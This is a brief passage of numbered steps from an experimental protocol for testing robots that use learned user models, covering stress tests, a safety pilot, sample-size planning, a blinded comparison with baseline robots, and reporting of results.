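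7. Run the stress tests and record the point at which each policy fails. Compare that point with the range of behaviour that the recordings can't rule out.
8. Run a small pilot to check safety and estimate the standard deviation. Calculate the sample size, add a fifth or more for lost data, and publish the plan.
9. In the trial, balance the order of the robots and don't tell participants which is which. Include the learned model, the experts' models, the simple rule and the robot without a user model.
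10. Publish the margin and the 90% interval for the main measure, along with the results for every robot. After deployment, log corrections that the model can't explain, since they may point to a missing feature.
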